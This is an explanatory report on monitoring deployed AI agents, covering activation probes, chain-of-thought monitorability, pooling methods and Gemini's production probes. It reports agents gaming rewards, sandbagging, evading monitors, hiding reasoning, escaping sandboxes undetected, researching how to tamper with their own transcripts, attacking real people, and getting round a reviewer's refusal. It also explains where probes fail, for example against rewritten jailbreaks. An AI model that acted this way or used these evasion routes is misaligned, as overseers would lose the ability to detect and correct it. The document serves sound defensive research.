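# Monitoring the internal states of deployed AI agents, and what safety-critical engineering says about deploying them

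## What is an AI agent's internal state, and what does monitoring it mean?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next action. Agents write and run code, browse the internet and work alongside other agents, often for long stretches with little human attention. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Developers therefore monitor them, mostly by checking text, meaning what an agent reads, writes and does. Some developers now also check the numbers that the model computes as it produces text. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent has to judge how far to rely on such checks. Aviation, rail and nuclear engineers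 have long faced a similar question about their own machines, and several of those industries answer it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with an integer that marks its place in the model's vocabulary. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The command `rm -rf build_old`, which deletes the folder `build_old` and everything in it, becomes a handful of integers.

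For each integer, the model looks up a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard design, in which every layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a small neural network). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP then transforms the result separately at each token. Both add their output to the list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

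Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. A model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per list would produce 480,000 numbers per token in the residual stream alone, or 48 billion over a session of 100,000 tokens.

Developers do not choose what these numbers stand for. They design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Activations carry rich information about what the model is computing, but as raw numbers they are opaque to a human reader, according to Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Looking at the numbers one at a time is of limited help, because a single artificial neuron tends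 to respond to several unrelated things. Internal monitors therefore look for patterns across many numbers at once, most often with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property.

Besides the activations of the current token, an agent's internal state includes the key-value cache. Attention needs certain results, known as keys and values, from every earlier token, and the serving software stores them in this cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them each time. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of four production traces from Microsoft's M365, describes how the cache fills. The model first processes its whole input, computing the keys and values of every token (the "prefill"), and then generates output one token at a time. Keeping an agent's cache between model calls, while a tool runs or the session sits idle, is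 useful because the next call will need nearly all of it again.

In current designs, this cache is determined by the text and the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), so anyone who has both can run the text through the model again and recover the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes DART, a monitor for multi-turn agents that works this way. DART processes the conversation so far again in a separate pass, takes the activations at one chosen layer, and compares them with a single reference direction by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

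### The agent loop

The software around a model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model into an agent. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so the server can reuse the computation it has already done.

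A model accepts only a limited number of tokens at a time, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter list of items. From then on, the model computes its internal state from the shortened version. If the user said early on to leave a certain folder alone and compaction removed that instruction, later activations cannot reflect it.

Many agents also keep memory files, which are notes that the agent writes to disk in one session and reads back in another. The files don't preserve the activations that produced the notes. Taylor, summarising the UK institute's report *Loss of Oversight* (2026), lists text-based memory among the properties that make today's systems easier to oversee, and warns that future systems may store memories as vectors, which people cannot read directly. An agent can also start sub-agents, which are further runs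 of a model, each with its own prompt and part of the job. Each sub-agent has its own activations and cache, so a monitor attached only to the main agent misses them. Starting a sub-agent is routine. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, can do it without approval even in Manual mode, which asks the user before most edits and commands.

### Internal state and external record

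An agent's internal state consists of the model's activations and its cached keys and values. The external record consists of the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls with their outputs, and the logs. Internal monitoring, which researchers call white-box monitoring, means automatically checking the activations while the model works. External monitoring, or black-box monitoring, means checking the external record. Today this is usually done by a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning.

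A model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, is text that the model outputs, so it belongs to the external record even though it can look like a view of the inside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judges in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that chains of thought often correlate meaningfully with a model's high-level reasoning but are not guaranteed to reflect the underlying computation perfectly. Internal and external evidence both contribute to monitorability, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. In practice, the two kinds of evidence have not been used equally. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names actions, activations and chain of thought as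 possible sources of monitorability, and says the company has so far relied on chain of thought.

What a company can monitor depends on where the agent's parts run. Codex's harness runs on the user's machine, so a company that uses the agent can log every command. The model runs on a server, which sends back its reasoning only as a summary and an encrypted block, so the company has no access to the full reasoning or the activations. The provider has access to both, but it learns about events on the user's machine only through what the harness sends back. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has access to the commands, the full reasoning and the activations.

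### A coding agent about to delete files

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to free up space on a full disk. The agent lists the project's folders. One of them, `build_old`, looks like leftovers from an earlier version but holds the only copy of some customer data.

The folder listing enters the model as tokens, and the model computes activations for each one before it writes anything. An internal monitor can already produce a score at this point, while an external monitor has only the listing, which is innocuous. The model then writes its reasoning, perhaps that `build_old` is stale output and safe to remove. A monitor that reads chains of thought can now check that text, and an internal monitor can check the activations behind each of its tokens. Next the model writes the tool call, `rm -rf build_old`. The files are still unchanged, because the harness has received the call as text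 but has not yet run it.

This is the last good moment to step in. In Manual mode, Claude Code would stop here and ask the user, but this safeguard weakens with use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts and stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, the default in recent versions for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. No mode automatically approves deletions that the software recognises as hitting critical paths, although users can switch off that prompt in the most permissive mode. An ordinary project folder might well not count as critical. Once the command runs, the log records it, and an alarm raised then helps investigators but does not restore the data.

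An internal monitor can flag the problem slightly earlier in this case, but an external monitor can also flag it in time if the harness waits for a verdict before running each command. It matters more whether the activations contain information that the text leaves out. If the model detected that the folder held customer data but its written reasoning omitted this, an internal monitor might catch what a reader of the text would miss. If the model never detected the customer data, the internal monitor may have nothing to find either.

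### Misuse, misbehaviour and honest error

The same command could have different causes. The user might be an intruder who wants to destroy a company's data, which is misuse. The agent might be deleting tests that its code fails so that its work appears to pass, which is misbehaviour. Or the agent might have mistaken a folder for rubbish, which is an honest error. A monitor that reads only commands receives the same `rm` line in all three cases.

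Much of the evidence of misuse is in the user's requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probe-based systems to detect it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, Google DeepMind's system checks only the user's input, Anthropic's checks the input together with the model's output, and neither addresses misbehaviour by the model itself.

An agent can misbehave even when its user has asked for nothing wrong, so the evidence of misbehaviour has to come from the agent. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire studied reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task as intended. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a stake in the result. It reported reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three open models and three agent benchmarks. Its researchers also found a pattern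 in the activations that accompanies the behaviour, and probes for that pattern caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed.

Honest errors are hard to detect through internal monitoring, because an agent that mistakes customer data for stale output may compute much the same things as an agent that is correctly deleting stale output. Monitoring might still help when the model's uncertainty is reflected in its internal state. Yu and colleagues mention detectors that look for fabricated answers in how activations change from layer to layer. But good results on one of these three targets are not evidence of good results on the other two, so a developer who reports that "monitoring works" should be able to say which target the tests covered.

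### Interpretability, auditing and monitoring

These three activities often use the same tools and are easy to confuse. Interpretability is research into what a model's internal computations represent and how they produce its behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues set a fairly demanding standard for understanding a network's decision-making. Researchers must be able to use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

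Auditing means examining a model before release. Auditors have time to use slow methods and investigate anything odd. For example, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's activations into English sentences and found signs that it was treating some situations as tests, with no mention of this in its output.

Monitoring means checking each run as it happens, or soon after. It has to be automatic because there are too many runs for people to read; Goodfire cites a single Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. At least the first stage also has to use little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal traffic, which starts with activation probes and escalates to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation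 and finally a human response. This kind of monitoring does not require full interpretability. A probe can be useful because its score tends to rise when something is wrong, even if nobody knows why, although not knowing why makes it harder to predict where the probe will stop working.

### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it sets off an alarm. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of unsafe cases that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of safe cases that do. In a made-up example of how the two rates move together, 100 of 10,000 agent runs are unsafe, the other 9,900 are safe, and the monitor scores each run between 0 and 1.

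| Threshold | Alarms in 100 unsafe runs | Alarms in 9,900 safe runs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 99 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 990 | 90% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches 30 more unsafe runs and raises 891 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm and how bad a missed case would be. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that measurements of monitoring performance could inform how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs in deployment. Any such measurement also depends on the unit used. When a run contains hundreds of actions, a false-alarm rate of 1% per action produces far more false alarms than a rate of 1% per run.

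Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance across all thresholds with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen unsafe case a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers calculate it by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and measuring the area under the curve. Plotting only the two thresholds in the table, and drawing straight lines from the bottom-left corner through both points to the top-right corner, gives an area of about 0.93.

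About 0.86 of the 0.93 AUROC comes from the part of the curve where the monitor flags more than 10% of safe runs, which few operators could tolerate. Two monitors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how many unsafe runs they catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

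## Why look inside an agent when its actions and written reasoning can be read?

The obvious way to supervise an agent is to read what it writes and does. Its written reasoning is in ordinary language, so a person can check it, and a capable model can check far more of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and others, called this a unique opportunity because a monitor can look for an intent to misbehave as well as for the misbehaviour. It also warned that the opportunity may be fragile and that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

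Early tests were encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore make an agent easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model that reasons at length. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly, but it uses more compute overall. The monitor can also be weaker than the agent. Weak monitors did better with more computing time, and they gained more from it when they could read the reasoning.

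An agent's actions alone are often enough to expose gross damage, but they are much less useful for detecting sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) points out that if a model does poor work on AI safety research, observers can't tell from its actions alone whether it was unwilling or unable to do better.

Written reasoning also helps after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) quotes the agents' reasoning to show how they came to join the attack, and concludes that the main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The investigators also found that agents had extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts,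 so investigators can't assume the external record is intact. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR has found no evidence of successful tampering with the reasoning itself.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company used a test suite built by Guan and colleagues. The model under test performs a task, then a second model, here GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the monitor and answers a question about what the first model did. In some tasks the researchers put a hint in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. In others they ask which steps the model took, or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The monitor sees the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. The score is essentially the detection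 rate multiplied by the share of cases without the behavior in question that the monitor correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths when it saw only the reasoning, and it also did worse when it saw the full record. It did better on Astra when it saw only the actions, partly because Astra's final answers acknowledged the hint more often in two sets of tasks, which is a real improvement. In another set, it did better only because Astra was clumsier at concealing a leak of confidential figures.

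Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests the gap with Sol largely closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but in others longer reasoning did not help. On one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted because the researchers had changed the prompt, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a cheating workaround as normal code modularization, while Sol more openly called it a way to bypass the constraint. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but such reasoning makes monitoring harder even if it isn't deliberate.

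OpenAI also measured how well the model can control its reasoning when instructed to. A low score is reassuring, because a model that cannot control its reasoning probably cannot use it to mislead. Each task pairs a benchmark question with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question, and Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug before answering correctly.

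OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence comes from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that these show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. But the shorter reasoning appeared without any such instruction. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew that one was present, which Sol had not done. However, the company found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside unrelated text, and the desk-and-mug question needed little more than recall. The risk is therefore probably greatest for misbehaviour that takes little thought.

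OpenAI released the model anyway, largely because Astra behaved better than Sol in its alignment tests. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol drew 73. But OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought, so the drop might partly reflect reasoning that reveals less. Astra also did well on tests that score actions, which are less open to this doubt. In one of these tests, after an automatic reviewer refused to allow an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

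### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In the week of the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, explains that an ordinary model sends each token through its layers once, and to reason for longer it has to write text and read it back in. A looped model sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. This saves a lot of computing power, but the extra passes produce no readable text.

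Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that chains of thought had been one of the only ways to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Several experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI does not.

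Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that do not depend on architecture. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models and says it did not intend this. In the system card, the company is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain why Astra controls its reasoning better, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it in training. It reports that this control increased during reinforcement learning (training by reward), along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

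OpenAI's denial answers only part of the criticism, because it concerns control over the chain of thought, whereas looping would most naturally increase how much a model can work out between one written token and the next. If the two abilities rose together, the cause of one is relevant to explaining the other. Outsiders cannot resolve this without details of the architecture, which Pachocki has said OpenAI will share later. Redwood Research has proposed that companies publish independently verified reports on the "opaque serial depth" of their most capable models, roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can run without producing anything readable. The verifiers would not need to see the designs, because interviews with staff and a whistleblowing channel could be enough.

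### Problems solved without written steps

The decline extends beyond one company. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), written for UK AISI and based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. The institute then tracked those foundations in its tests of unreleased models. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions, 凤凰网 reports.

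One of the institute's tests measures how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models tested before it could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Gould, Ward and colleagues use a similar measure on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimate a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. As this horizon grows, an agent can plan more without leaving a trace in its chain of thought.

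UK AISI also had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The institute was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so action monitoring still works best where misbehaviour is hard to carry out.

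### Tests that a model recognises as tests

Behavioural tests are informative only if a model behaves in the test much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test, undermines that assumption. In one pre-release test by UK AISI, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Given those rates and the three-day testing period, Apollo judged that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

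A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so the 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 adjusted its behaviour in nearly every run. Anthropic has tried to measure how often test awareness affects what the model does. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's internal activity ties test awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without those figures nobody can say how far to discount a good test result.

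The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it detects a test, but a model can also behave badly because it treats a real situation as one. During a UK AISI hacking evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A monitor that took "this is only a simulation" at face value would have let the attack through.

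One reason to examine a model's internal states is that it can treat a situation as a test without writing that it is doing so, as Anthropic found when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, in response to Astra's results.

### Do activations contain anything that the text does not?

It is tempting to conclude that activations reveal what the text leaves out. In one strict sense they cannot, as Gao shows in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). Let O be everything observable up to the moment of monitoring, including every token that the model has read or written. Let A be the activations, and let Y be whatever the monitor has to predict, such as whether the agent will carry out an attacker's instruction. The model computes A from O by a fixed function f, which includes its weights, so A = f(O). It follows that

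I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h that computes an alarm from the activations can therefore be applied to the text as h(f(O)), so a reader with unlimited ability who had the text and knew the model could do at least as well as any probe. Choosing tokens at random doesn't change this, because each chosen token becomes part of the text that the model processes next.

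Real monitors don't meet these conditions. Some have access to only part of O. For example, a company that receives a summary of an agent's reasoning could learn a good deal from the activations, but perhaps just as much from the full reasoning. Gao asks researchers to say when a monitor has only part of O, because otherwise a probe may appear to add information that was already in the text.

More importantly, no real reader has unlimited ability. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, so under the formula, being told the primes adds no information. But someone who knows only the product might never find them. Similarly, a text monitor, which is usually a different model from the agent, has to infer from the text what the agent has already computed.

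A probe can be more accurate here. Suppose the coding agent that wants to delete `build_old` has seen a listing of 3,000 files and has internally matched some of the names to live customer records. A weaker reviewing model may miss the match in the same listing, but a probe trained for this can pick up the result of the agent's own inference. Gao notes that a small text classifier may need much more data or computing power to recover features that a probe finds in the activations, and examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce. In two of the four settings Gao studied, activations substantially improved detection at low false-alarm rates. The advantage could well grow as models write less. When Astra solves a 40-minute problem without written steps, the text contains only the problem and the answer, so a monitor must either work out the steps again or look for them in the activations.

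Probes are also faster than reviewing models and use less compute. A probe can produce a score before the agent writes anything, as in the file-deletion example, while a reviewing model has to wait for the text and then read it. The agent has already computed the activations, so a simple probe on a list of 8,000 numbers adds about 8,000 multiplications per token. A reviewing model with 10 billion weights would typically need around 10 billion. The difference matters at scale. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic for customers by reading reasoning and actions, and says this takes significant compute.

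None of this guarantees that reading activations will help in a particular case. The activations may encode the relevant fact in a form that no available probe can detect. And a working probe shows only that a property can be predicted from the activations, not that the agent has a hidden intention. Gao argues that to show the activations helped, researchers have to compare the probe with a competitive text monitor given the same record at the same moment. To claim that the probe is also more efficient, they have to give both the same amount of data or computing power.

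## How does a probe turn internal activity into a warning?

A probe multiplies each number in a list of activations by a weight, adds up the products, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The hard parts are finding weights that detect the right property and deciding what to do with the thousands of totals that a long session produces.

### Fitting the weights

The baseline method, described by Tillman and Mossing (2025) in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is to take a labelled dataset, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions. *Undercurrent* (2026) includes an example that runs on a laptop and detects toxic comments using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The example runs 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic according to crowd ratings,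 through the model and records the activations at the last token of each, by which point the model has processed the whole comment. It fits the probe's weights on 70% of the comments, uses 15% to decide which round of fitting to keep, and tests the probe on the remaining 15%. Doing this separately for five layers gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.85. Each run took about four minutes, almost all of it spent computing the activations.

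Let x be the list of activations for one token and w a list of weights of the same length. The probe's score is

s = w·x + b

where w·x is the sum of the products and b is a constant. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 6 becomes 99.8% and a score of −2 becomes 12%.

Fitting starts from arbitrary probe weights and leaves the language model itself unchanged. For each training example, the software compares p with the label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. The penalty is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a safe one, so a wrong score near 0 or 1 adds much more to the total than a wrong score near 0.5. The software then shifts the weights a little to reduce the total penalty. The shift from a single example is proportional to (y − p)x, so a harmful example with too low a score moves w towards its activations,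 and a safe example with too high a score moves w away from its activations. After many rounds the weights almost stop changing, and the operator keeps them fixed from then on.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) points out that a probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples, which may not be what its builders intended. If all the harmful examples mention passwords and none of the safe ones do, the probe may simply detect passwords. The study tested probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. In the study, probes with standard training flagged most of the harmless cases that resembled attacks. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for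 harmful requests similarly flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. The usual remedy is to add "hard negatives", safe examples that look dangerous, to the training data.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

The probe scores every token, but the operator needs one verdict for a prompt or a session. Pooling combines the token scores into one, and it matters a great deal when the input is long.

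The simplest method is to take the mean of the token scores. If one token in a 1,000-token session scores 6 and the other 999 score −2, the mean is (6 − 1,998)/1,000 = −1.992, almost the same as for a harmless session. The maximum is 6, which would set off an alarm at any reasonable threshold.

A moving average lies between these two. At each token, the software computes a new running score as α times the token's score plus (1 − α) times the old running score. The verdict depends on the highest running score. With α = 0.5, the running score in the example jumps from −2 to 2 at the harmful token and drops back to 0 at the next one.

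An attention probe computes a weighted mean, using a second list of weights, q, to give each token a relevance r = q·x. Each token counts in proportion to e^r. If the harmful token's relevance is 5 higher than every other token's, it counts as much as 148 of them, because e^5 is about 148. That is enough to outweigh all the others combined in a prompt of 100 tokens, but not in one of 1,000.

The maximum of rolling means reduces this dilution by sliding a short window, say ten tokens, along the text and taking the highest window average as the final score. A plain average over ten tokens still dilutes a single harmful token, but a run of ten harmful tokens gives the full score of 6. If the probe also applies attention weights inside the window, even a single harmful token stands out. The table shows each method's score for a text with one token scoring 6 and the others scoring −2.

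| Method | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Attention over the whole text | 2.80 | −0.97 | −2.00 |
| Highest moving average (α = 0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Highest plain mean of 10 tokens | −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Highest attention-weighted mean of 10 tokens | 5.54 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The maximum looks best here only because the example contains no false spikes. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, the maximum would raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of 1,000-token sessions and 63% of million-token sessions. Averaging over a short window reduces this risk, because the tokens around a stray spike usually score low.

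### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using them to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work and, to some extent, ordinary coding requests, which are far more common.

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short benign ones and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The probes read a single layer halfway through the model. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set, which contained only short prompts. They also used this set to choose the threshold.

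The test set was deliberately different. It included long prompts in which the researchers placed a harmful request among the code of several software projects, either at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The test set also included known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. In a further test, called automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories that contained the harmful request. An automated check made sure that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful answers.

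To choose a threshold, the researchers weighted each kind of error by how bad they judged it to be: 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a benign security question, and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. One false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten missed attacks, which they justify by saying that real attacks are rare. In an earlier version, which gave a missed attack a weight of only 1, the probe they eventually selected missed 9.96% of long attacks, compared with 3.03% under the later weights.

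| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long benign prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
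| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The results for long prompts match the arithmetic in the previous table. The mean linear probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but nearly every long one. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. Taking maxima avoided these misses on long attacks but flagged most long benign prompts. The maximum of rolling means, with attention weights inside each ten-token window, did well on both long attacks and long benign prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose this design after comparing test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

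Training on long prompts also works, but it made training 22 times as expensive. With 8,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a single layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes. The full set does not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the software has to keep moving data in and out. The attention probe trained this way had a weighted test error of 2.38%, against 2.64% for the selected probe. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, search through about 2,500 probe designs. On its own, it found a probe that uses a variant of the maximum and has an error of 2.53%.

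No design worked well on the rewritten attacks. The selected probe missed 42.46% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to act as a classifier. Only two probes missed fewer than Flash, and they flagged 14% and 44% of the long benign prompts. A variant of the selected probe missed 22.97% of the rewritten attacks, but its overall error varied much more between training runs. The selected probe also missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several turns, which is a concern for agents because their sessions consist of many turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini products.

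### Cascades of cheap and expensive monitors

A probe can be the first monitor in a cascade, where it checks every case and passes some to a monitor that uses more compute. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags prompts that score above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies those in between.

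To find good thresholds, the researchers start with a cascade that refers every case to Flash. They then shift cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, at each step choosing the cases that add the least error. The error can fall at first, because the probe is right about some cases that Flash gets wrong. The best cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The share of cases it referred to Flash is about 8% in the main text but about 3% in an appendix, and the lower figure fits the reported cost better. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

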